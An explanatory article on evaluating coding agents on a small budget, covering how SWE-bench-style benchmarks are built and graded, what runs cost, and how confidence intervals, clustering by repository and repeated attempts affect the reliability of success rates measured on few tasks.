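# Evaluating coding agents on a small budget: task subsets, small suites and their statistical reliability

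## What does evaluating a coding agent involve, and where does the money go?

A coding agent is a language model together with the software through which it reads, edits and tests code. This software, called the scaffold or harness, supplies tools and memory and controls the order of steps and when to retry after an error. Developers usually evaluate an agent by counting the tasks it solves on a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming tasks with automatic grading. Most benchmarks have between a few dozen and a few thousand tasks. An agent can spend minutes or hours on one task, and the model's provider charges for all the text the model reads and writes. Evaluating one agent in full can therefore cost from a few dollars to nearly $10,000, and people with smaller budgets run some of the tasks and infer the results on the rest.

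### From bug report to verdict

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, where users file issues (bug reports or feature requests) and developers answer with pull requests (proposed changes to the code). They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

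Suppose a user of a plotting library reports that a chart with no data raises an error instead of showing an empty frame. This example is invented, but issues like it are common. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. Across the benchmark, the issue text averages 195 words, and the codebase averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.

*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one way to run such a task. Epoch AI starts a container, a small isolated Linux system, with the repository and its dependencies inside. It cuts off the network and deletes all version history later than the issue so that the agent can't look up the human solution. The prompt describes the issue, the tools and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text). The model then works in a loop, in which it reasons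 and issues a command, and the scaffold runs the command in the container and returns the output. For the empty chart, an agent might search for the drawing function, reproduce the error, edit two lines and rerun the existing tests. The loop ends when the model submits its work or exceeds a limit, which Epoch AI sets at 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million tokens read from cache. If the model exceeds a limit, its code is graded as it stands.

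The result is a patch, a list of changed lines. The grader applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix; in this example, one would draw a chart with no data. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass, so an agent cannot fix the empty chart by breaking ordinary ones. If the patch applies and every test passes, the agent has solved the task. An agent that passes eight of nine fail-to-pass tests scores zero, the same as one that changed nothing. Conn (2026) objects in *DeltaSelect* that this discards evidence of partial progress, which matters more when there are few attempts to learn from.

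Evaluations also need a rule for scoring unfinished attempts, and these rules differ. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives zero to attempts that end in an error, time out or stop at a safety refusal. DeepSWE, a newer suite, also counts timeouts as failures, but according to Epoch AI, its scoring excludes provider and infrastructure errors.

### Attempts, success rates and the results matrix

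One execution of one agent on one task is an attempt. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt each; leaderboards often print it as pass@1. Put the outcomes of several agents in a table, with a row per agent and a column per task, and you have a results matrix. In the notation of Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i solved task j and 0 if it did not, and with m tasks the success rate is

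yᵢ = (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ) / m.

Where an agent makes several attempts at a task, Xᵢⱼ is the fraction that succeeded. An invented matrix with three agents and five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Task pass rate | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0% | |

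The bottom row, the share of agents that solved each task, is the usual measure of a task's difficulty.

Each row reports the result for a model and a scaffold together. Conn cites a 5.1-point change in GPT-5.5's score on one version of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, when only the scaffold changed. A published success rate for GPT-5.5 is therefore incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

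### The main suites

SWE-bench has several smaller versions. Verified contains the 500 tasks that remained after 93 software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, mostly bug fixes. Verified Mini (Hobbhahn, 2025) is a 50-task subset of Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) instead introduced 1,865 longer problems from 41 repositories. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that 731 of them are public.

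Other suites have fewer tasks, but the agent attempts each one several times. A typical Terminal-Bench task is to train a text classifier that fits in 150 megabytes and reaches a given accuracy. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 repositories, so a model cannot have memorised a published fix.

| Suite | Tasks | Attempts per task | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1 | 2,294 |
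| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 | 445 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4 | 452 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 396 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 3 | 198 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 124 | 3 | 372 |

Evaluators sometimes run fewer tasks than a benchmark contains. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5.

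The last three rows of the table make up the November 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's coding index. FrontierCode grades a code change by whether a maintainer would merge it, and gives either zero or a score between 70 and 100 percent. SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of questions about how a codebase works. The index's software-engineering part has already changed twice since the index started in May 2026, from a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to DeepSWE in June and then to FrontierCode in October.

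Verified now barely distinguishes the best agents. On *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a since-archived leaderboard from the evaluation company Vals AI, the top three agents had scores of 97.0, 96.4 and 96.2 percent on September 1. Three tasks separate first place from second, and one task separates second from third. Researchers still use older suites. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), from November, uses 20 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and *MemTrace* (2026), from October, uses all of DeepSWE. Older suites come with large results matrices from past agents, but newer ones still have tasks that strong agents fail, so anyone choosing a suite for a small evaluation has to weigh one advantage against the other.

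### What a run costs

The most complete public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, not all of them about coding, for about $40,000. That averages $1.84 per attempt. It is also a bare-bones design, since, as Ndzomga points out, the money paid for at most two scaffolds per benchmark and one run of each combination. Ndzomga later counted 242 runs at a total of about $46,000 and broke the costs down for seven of the benchmarks:

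| Benchmark | Tasks | Median per run | Highest per run | Median per task | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 | $0.05–17.14 |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 | $0.02–5.37 |
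| SciCode (scientific code) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 | $0.00–0.90 |

Repairing real repositories costs the most per task. The range in the first row is easy to misread, though. It runs from the cheapest agent's average to the dearest agent's average, and says nothing about how much single tasks vary within one run. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, HAL's own leaderboard for the suite, shows who sits at the two ends. The $0.08 agent used DeepSeek R1 and solved none of the 50 tasks. The $32 agent used Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort and solved 54 percent. A low bill may just mean that the agent gave up early, and a high one guarantees nothing either: an agent with OpenAI's o3 spent $585.71 and also solved nothing. (HAL priced these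 runs without the discounts for cached text, so the true bills were lower.)

The bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Prices vary widely. In HAL's set, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash $0.10. The number of tokens grows quickly over an attempt because each call to the model sends the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, an attempt of 40 turns sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million input tokens, and an attempt of 80 turns sends 6.48 million, almost four times as many. Caching reduces the cost of this repeated input considerably. At the August 2026 rates that Conn lists for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, a million fresh input tokens cost $0.20 and a million cached ones $0.02.

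The scaffold determines how many turns the agent takes and how much text each one adds, so it affects the cost even with the same model. HAL ran Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort on Verified Mini in two scaffolds. One run cost $1,599.90 and solved 54 percent of the tasks, while the other cost $399.93 and solved 46 percent.

Those prices are for 2025 models. In Vals AI's September 2026 results for the full Verified suite, Claude Opus 5 averaged $1.29, 1.09 million tokens and 9 minutes 37 seconds per task. At that rate, 500 tasks cost $645 and take 80 hours if run one after another, while 50 tasks cost about $65. The leading agent's price per task has hardly changed in over a year. In June 2025, Vals AI's *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released* listed Claude Sonnet 4 in first place, at $1.24 per task and with 65 percent of tasks solved.

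Cheap models have made running a full benchmark affordable for almost anyone. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) covers 76 agents, nearly all in the same scaffold. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 85.0 percent of the tasks at $3.07 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 79.0 percent at $0.05. One pass over the 89 tasks therefore costs $273 with the first and under $5 with the second. With a model as cheap as Luna, the reason to run a subset is to save time.

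Harder suites are expensive again. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the total cost of each leaderboard run on its 66 tasks, each of which can take an agent up to eight hours. The totals range from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5, in first place with 64.8 percent, cost $4,700. The published success rates are all consistent with multiples of 1/330, which suggests five attempts at each task and therefore roughly $14 per attempt for Opus 5.5. The same model cost $0.50 per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though in a different scaffold. Price and score are only loosely related here too. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2 percent, but Astra cost $3,300 and Sol cost $600.

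Private suites can be much smaller. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web-framework project, tests agents on 21 tasks of its own, giving each agent three attempts per task. The 63 attempts by GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model, cost $3.31 in total.

### What a cheap evaluation is for

People run small evaluations for at least four reasons, and a set of tasks that serves one of them can mislead on another.

A subset used to estimate a success rate, such as "this agent solves about 60 percent of Verified", must contain easy and hard tasks in the same proportions as the full benchmark, or the analyst must correct for the difference. In the invented matrix above, leaving out tasks 1 and 5 would raise agent A's success rate from 60 to 67 percent and lower agent C's from 20 percent to zero.

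The same omission doesn't affect the ranking of agents, because every agent solved task 1 and none solved task 5. Dropping both saves two fifths of the attempts. Terminal-Bench's maintainers similarly removed two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Ndzomga applies the idea with a rule that keeps only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of past agents solved. However, the raw score on such a subset no longer estimates the score on the full set of tasks.

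Deciding between two agents is a narrower problem still. Typically a developer has changed a prompt or a tool and wants to know whether the new version is better. Both versions should run on the same tasks, and only the tasks where their outcomes differ help show which is better. Agents A and B above differ on tasks 3 and 4, and each solves one that the other fails, so the five tasks give no reason to prefer either. Conn built DeltaSelect for this decision and says it is not a leaderboard. It fixes a small set of tasks before the first comparison and keeps it unchanged. The old version must also fail some of the tasks, because otherwise the new version cannot score higher.

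To estimate running cost, an evaluation has to measure dollars per attempt instead of passes and failures. Failed attempts count in full, and a few very long attempts can make up much of the total. A subset chosen for its difficulty can cost more or less than ordinary work. The evaluation also has to use the scaffold that the user will run. When Conn moved eight DeepSWE tasks from the benchmark's scaffold to OpenAI's Codex, with the same model and reasoning level, they cost between 1.5 and 3.5 times the published estimate.

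## How precise is a success rate measured on a few dozen tasks?

If an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, the best estimate of its success rate is 60 percent, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have produced a different count. Because of this task-sampling error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent. The agent could fail more often than it succeeds, or it could solve almost three tasks in four.

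### The standard error and the textbook interval

Imagine that the evaluator draws n tasks at random from a very large stock of similar ones, and that the agent would solve a share p of the whole stock. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this imaginary stock a super-population. Some tasks in it are harder than others, but a task drawn blindly still has probability p of ending in success. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With probability p the outcome lies 1 − p above the average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The average squared deviation, or variance, is therefore

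p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of solved tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Nobody knows p, so the evaluator uses the measured rate p̂ in its place. For 30 of 50, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. (With one attempt per task, this figure already includes run-to-run variation, the luck of the single attempt.)

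By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95 percent of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The textbook 95 percent interval is therefore p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, known as the normal or Wald interval. Here it runs from 46.4 to 73.6 percent.

The 95 percent describes the method used to compute the interval. If many evaluators each drew their own 50 tasks and computed an interval, 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true success rate p. The share that actually contain it is called the method's coverage. The 95 percent also assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if an evaluator checks the score after every task and stops when it looks good.

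Published error bars are often shorter than this. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that bars of one standard error on each side shrink the visible uncertainty by about half. For 30 of 50, such a bar runs from 53 to 67 percent.

The normal interval is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. If an agent solves 20 of 20 tasks, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. If it solves 17 to 19 of 20, the upper limit exceeds 100 percent. At 19, for example, the interval runs from 85.4 to 104.6 percent.

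An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent solves all of 20 randomly drawn tasks with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. Across all possible scores, the normal interval for this agent contains the true rate only 64 percent of the time.

### Three intervals for small samples

The Wilson interval repairs the weak step, which was to compute the standard error from the measured rate. It consists of every candidate value p that lies within 1.96 of its *own* standard errors of the measured rate:

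|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 30 of 50 tasks solved, the interval is centred on 59.3 percent and runs from 46.2 to 72.4 percent. The centre is slightly below 60 because the formula in effect adds z² ≈ 3.84 imaginary tasks, half of them solved, which pulls the estimate towards 50 percent. When an agent solves every task, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which for 20 of 20 is 20/23.84, or 83.9 percent. When it solves none, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²). The agent with DeepSeek R1 that solved none of Verified Mini's 50 tasks could therefore have a true success rate of up to 7 percent.

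The statisticians Agresti and Coull proposed a shortcut that is easier to remember, which is to add two successes and two failures and then use the normal formula. For 30 of 50, this gives 32 of 54, and the limits match Wilson's to a tenth of a percentage point. For 20 of 20, the upper limit still exceeds 100 percent.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and works directly with binomial probabilities. With k tasks solved, its lower limit is the success rate at which an agent would solve k or more tasks with probability 2.5 percent. Its upper limit is the rate at which it would solve k or fewer with probability 2.5 percent. Software finds both as quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

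lower = 2.5 percent quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)
upper = 97.5 percent quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

When k = 0 the lower limit is 0, and when k = n the upper limit is 1. Coverage never falls below 95 percent, but this guarantee makes the interval wider.

A Bayesian analyst instead treats the success rate as uncertain. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior), then after k successes in n tasks the rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, called the posterior. The range between its 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles is a 95 percent credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying inside it. Many readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

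| Method | 30 of 50 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.4–73.6% | 85.4–104.6% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 46.2–72.4% | 76.4–99.1% | 83.9–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 45.2–73.6% | 75.1–99.9% | 83.2–100% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 46.1–72.4% | 76.2–98.8% | 83.9–99.9% |

When an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, the choice of interval method hardly matters. When it solves 19 of 20, the normal interval's lower limit is about nine points too high, and someone reading it would rule out a true success rate of 80 percent, which the other methods' intervals include.

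### What more tasks buy

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks. These are Wilson intervals for agents that solve 60 and 90 percent of the tasks they attempt:

| Tasks | Interval at 60% | Width (points) | Interval at 90% | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.7–78.1% | 39.5 | 69.9–97.2% | 27.3 |
| 50 | 46.2–72.4% | 26.2 | 78.6–95.7% | 17.0 |
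| 100 | 50.2–69.1% | 18.9 | 82.6–94.5% | 11.9 |
| 300 | 54.4–65.4% | 11.0 | 86.1–92.9% | 6.8 |
| 500 | 55.6–64.2% | 8.6 | 87.1–92.3% | 5.3 |

With a 60 percent success rate, the uncertainty is roughly 13 percentage points either way on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 4 points on all 500. Running all 500 costs about ten times as much.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tabulates the sample sizes needed to reach a chosen precision. The table is for text classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for agents. At a true success rate of 70 percent, an Agresti-Coull interval of ±10 points requires 78 tasks, ±5 points requires 320, and ±2.5 points requires 1,288, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At a true rate of 90 percent, the same intervals require 40, 145 and 562 tasks.

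### How the methods perform in simulations

A simulation can measure coverage because the person who runs it knows the true success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true rates evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), or 80,000 in total. For each evaluation they computed the intervals being compared, and they counted how often each type contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the coverage figures barely changed.

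Even at 100 tasks, the 95 percent normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, so it missed the true rate 1.5 times as often as it should. Coverage was even lower with fewer tasks.

The bootstrap did poorly too. This popular method draws new samples of n results from the n observed ones, with replacement, and takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting averages. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval, so a shortage of resamples doesn't explain the failure. Resampling cannot produce an outcome that the original sample lacks. If all 20 tasks succeed, every resample also contains 20 successes, and the interval has zero width, just as the normal one does. With 19 successes out of 20, the bootstrap interval runs from 85 to 100 percent, and its lower end is again far too high.

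The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at all four sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Beta posterior. They see no reason to look for a sample size above which the normal interval is safe, since both alternatives take one line of code and perform no worse in large samples.

They drew the true rates from the same flat distribution they used as the prior, which favours the Bayesian method. When they drew the rates from narrower distributions instead, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though the problem faded quickly as the samples grew.

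Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods in two settings. In the synthetic one, the success rates took twelve fixed values between 2 and 98 percent. In the other, Arawjo drew small random subsets from real benchmark results and checked whether each interval contained the full benchmark's score, which is very nearly the situation of someone running a subset. Coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals was as follows:

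| Tasks | Normal, synthetic | Bootstrap, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Normal, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

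The normal interval performs so badly on the synthetic data partly because seven of the twelve rates lie within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, where it is least reliable. The problem is much smaller on real results and disappears by 100 tasks, but those results come from language models answering questions, not from coding agents repairing repositories. For an agent with a success rate near 50 percent, the normal interval loses little accuracy. But the best agents now solve more than 95 percent of Verified, and at rates that high the interval fails even with fairly large subsets.

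The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall below 95 percent. For the agent with a true rate of 95 percent and 20 tasks, it is about 92 percent, and the lowest coverage Arawjo found in any synthetic setting was 90.8 percent. An evaluator who needs at least 95 percent coverage in every case should use the wider Clopper-Pearson interval. For everyone else, Wilson is a good default, and Arawjo also chose it.

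### The fixed benchmark and the tasks beyond it

So far, the quantity being estimated has been the agent's success rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Evaluators often want only the score the agent would get on all 500 tasks of Verified, so that they can compare it with a leaderboard. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across a broader population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

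For the fixed benchmark, every task the evaluator runs removes some of the uncertainty for good, because its result goes straight into the final score. Only the tasks not yet run remain unknown. If the evaluator draws n of the benchmark's N tasks at random, without repeats, the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

With 50 of 500 tasks, the factor is √(450/499) = 0.95, which reduces the standard error by only 5 percent. With 250 tasks, it is 0.71, a reduction of almost 30 percent. The next table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for an agent that solves 60 percent of the tasks.

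| Tasks run, of 500 | Correction factor | SE for further tasks | SE for the 500-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |

The correction also works in the Wilson formula, with n(N − 1)/(N − n) in place of n. For 50 tasks that number is 55, and solving 30 of them gives an interval of 46.9 to 71.8 percent. For 250 tasks, half the benchmark, it is 499, so the benchmark's own score can be estimated as precisely as performance on tasks in general could be from 499 independent tasks.

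The correction doesn't apply if the evaluator wants to know how the agent will do on further tasks, however much of the benchmark the agent has run. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard for Verified is 97.0 percent, which has no task-sampling error as a measure of performance on those 500 tasks, although another run could produce a different score. If the score is used to estimate performance on other tasks of this kind, its Wilson interval is 95.1 to 98.2 percent, which also contains the scores of the agents in second and third place. Someone choosing an agent for their own codebase needs this wider interval.

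### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas above assume independent tasks, but the tasks in Verified are not independent, since most come from three projects. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) counts 231 of the 500 tasks from the web framework Django, 75 from the algebra library SymPy, 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 150 from nine other projects. An agent that copes well with Django's code probably does so on many of the 231 tasks, so its score partly measures how well it suits Django.

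Whether this affects the interval again depends on the target. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's guide, recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomization, meaning the thing selected at random. When someone draws 50 single tasks at random to estimate the 500-task score, that unit is the task, so the ordinary formula with the finite-population correction is right. The repositories matter to someone who wants to know how the agent will do on *other* projects, because the sample contains 12 projects and almost half of it comes from one of them.

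Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It adds to the ordinary variance the products of deviations for every pair of tasks in the same cluster:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p̂)(sⱼ − p̂),

where sᵢ is the result on task i and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks from the same repository. If two tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together, their product is positive on average and the standard error grows. The formula reduces to something easier to compute: for each repository, take the number of tasks solved minus the number expected at the overall rate, square it, add up the squares, take the root and divide by n. Here is an invented breakdown of the 30 solved out of 50:

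| Repository | Tasks | Solved | Expected at 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 23 | 17 | 13.8 | +3.2 |
| SymPy | 8 | 3 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| Sphinx | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| scikit-learn | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Matplotlib | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Astropy | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| xarray | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

The squares sum to 15.68, so the clustered standard error is √15.68/50, or 7.9 points instead of 6.9. Miller found that the effect of clustering varies widely on real data. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a set of exam questions grouped by reading passage, and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading test with many questions per passage. On MGSM, which repeats each maths problem in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

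For planning, Anglin uses the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With B tasks per cluster it is 1 + ρ(B − 1), where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Where clusters are unequal, Anglin suggests using the average cluster size for B. On Verified, this greatly understates the design effect, because the variance depends on the squares of the cluster sizes. The average repository has 42 tasks, but weighting each repository by its size raises the average to 129. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 7.4, compared with 3.0 using the unweighted average.

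A small random subset loses less information than its size suggests. With ρ again at 0.05, all 500 tasks carry as much information about other projects as 67 independent tasks would. A random 50 carry as much as about 31, because fewer of them share a repository. Running all 500 therefore costs ten times as much but only about doubles the effective sample. With ρ at 0.01, the figures are 219 and 44, so the full run gives about five times the effective sample. Both values of ρ are assumptions, and an evaluator would have to estimate the real one from a results matrix.

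Clustered standard errors need many clusters. If all 50 tasks came from Django, the formula would return zero, because the expected and actual numbers of solved tasks would be equal by construction. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered evaluations in which each cluster's success rate varied around the agent's overall rate. In small samples, the clustered normal interval fell well short of its nominal coverage, as did every method that ignored the clusters.

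Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave reliable intervals. It draws 10,000 candidate pairs of overall success rate and spread between clusters, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of tasks solved in every cluster, and computes the interval from the weighted pairs. The test favored this model because the model matched the process that generated the data. The test was also hard for the other methods because the simulated clusters had a median intraclass correlation of about 0.6, so tasks in a cluster mostly succeeded or failed together. Results within a repository are probably much less uniform.

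Anglin corrects the Wilson interval by dividing n in the formula by the design effect and multiplying the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. The second factor widens the interval when there are few clusters. In simulations with 5 to 50 clusters, a mean success rate of 90 percent and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1, the corrected interval had coverage close to 95 percent.

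The invented breakdown has seven repositories, so t is 2.45. Combined with the size-weighted design effect of 1.6 at ρ = 0.05, this reduces the 50 tasks to an effective 20, and the interval for 30 solved tasks widens from 46–72 percent to 39–78 percent. The wider range is more realistic for someone who plans to use the agent on a project outside the benchmark.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. Terminal-Bench 2.0's 445 attempts per agent cover only 89 tasks, so putting n = 445 into any formula that assumes independent tasks makes the interval too narrow. The trials in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, were also clustered, since many shared a game and a prompt. Resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals for single models that were a median of 4.1 times as wide as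 Wilson intervals, which treat every trial as independent.

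## Is it better to run more tasks or to repeat the same ones?

With a budget of 100 attempts, an evaluator can run 100 tasks once, 50 tasks twice or 20 tasks five times. Running 100 different tasks is best for estimating how often an agent solves tasks of a given kind. Repeats help when the evaluator has no more tasks to run, or only wants to know whether a change to the agent improves its results on a fixed set.

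### Splitting the variance

A language model picks each token partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent solves task i in a single attempt. If the evaluator draws n tasks at random and makes k attempts at each, the variance of the measured success rate is

[Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/k] / n.

Var(pᵢ) is the between-task variance, which is large when the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) is the within-task variance, the average over tasks of the variance in a single attempt's result. Tasks the agent always or never solves add nothing to it, and tasks it solves half the time add the most. Repeating tasks reduces only the within-task contribution to the variance of the overall score, while adding tasks reduces both contributions. With one attempt per task, the two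 variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance used in the ordinary standard error.

Take an invented agent that solves 60 percent of tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.18 and a within-task variance of 0.06. Here is what 100 attempts buy:

| Design | Between-task part | Within-task part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 4.9 points |
| 50 tasks, twice | 0.0036 | 0.0006 | 6.5 points |
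| 20 tasks, five times | 0.0090 | 0.0006 | 9.8 points |

The within-task part is the same in every row because the number of attempts is the same. All the extra error comes from having fewer tasks. With 20 tasks, the interval is twice as wide as with 100.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the error, but not below a certain level. On 50 tasks, this agent's standard error is 6.9 points with one attempt per task, 6.2 with five, and 6.0 with infinitely many. Miller works through a case with more run-to-run variation, in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, a second attempt at every task cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts cut it by two thirds. Using the second round of attempts on new tasks instead would cut it by half.

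### When repeats pay

The comparison so far treats new tasks as free. That is nearly true for someone who runs a subset of a published benchmark, but a team with its own suite has to write and check every task. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of attempts per task that gives the most precision for the money:

k = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt)].

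If a new task costs $300 in developer time and each attempt costs $3, the formula gives √(0.333 × 100) = 5.8, or about six attempts per task, for the invented agent. Variance changes little near this optimum, and three attempts per task would raise it by only about 2 percent for the same money.

If the evaluator only wants the agent's expected score on a fixed set of tasks, between-task variance doesn't contribute to the error. The standard error is then √(within-task variance/(nk)), and only repeats can reduce it. For the invented agent on 50 tasks, it is 3.5 points with one attempt per task, 2.4 with two and 1.5 with five. A developer testing whether a new prompt works better on a fixed suite is usually in this situation. However, a prompt that helps on those 50 tasks may not help on others.

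Repeating tasks can help even a developer who cares about tasks outside the suite. Two similar agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the between-task variance cancels when they run on the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this on SWE-bench Verified for two models trained from the same starting model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from run-to-run variation. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised the gap between the two models' scores from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. An attempt at a new task would still have helped at least as much as a repeat, but all 500 tasks were already in use.

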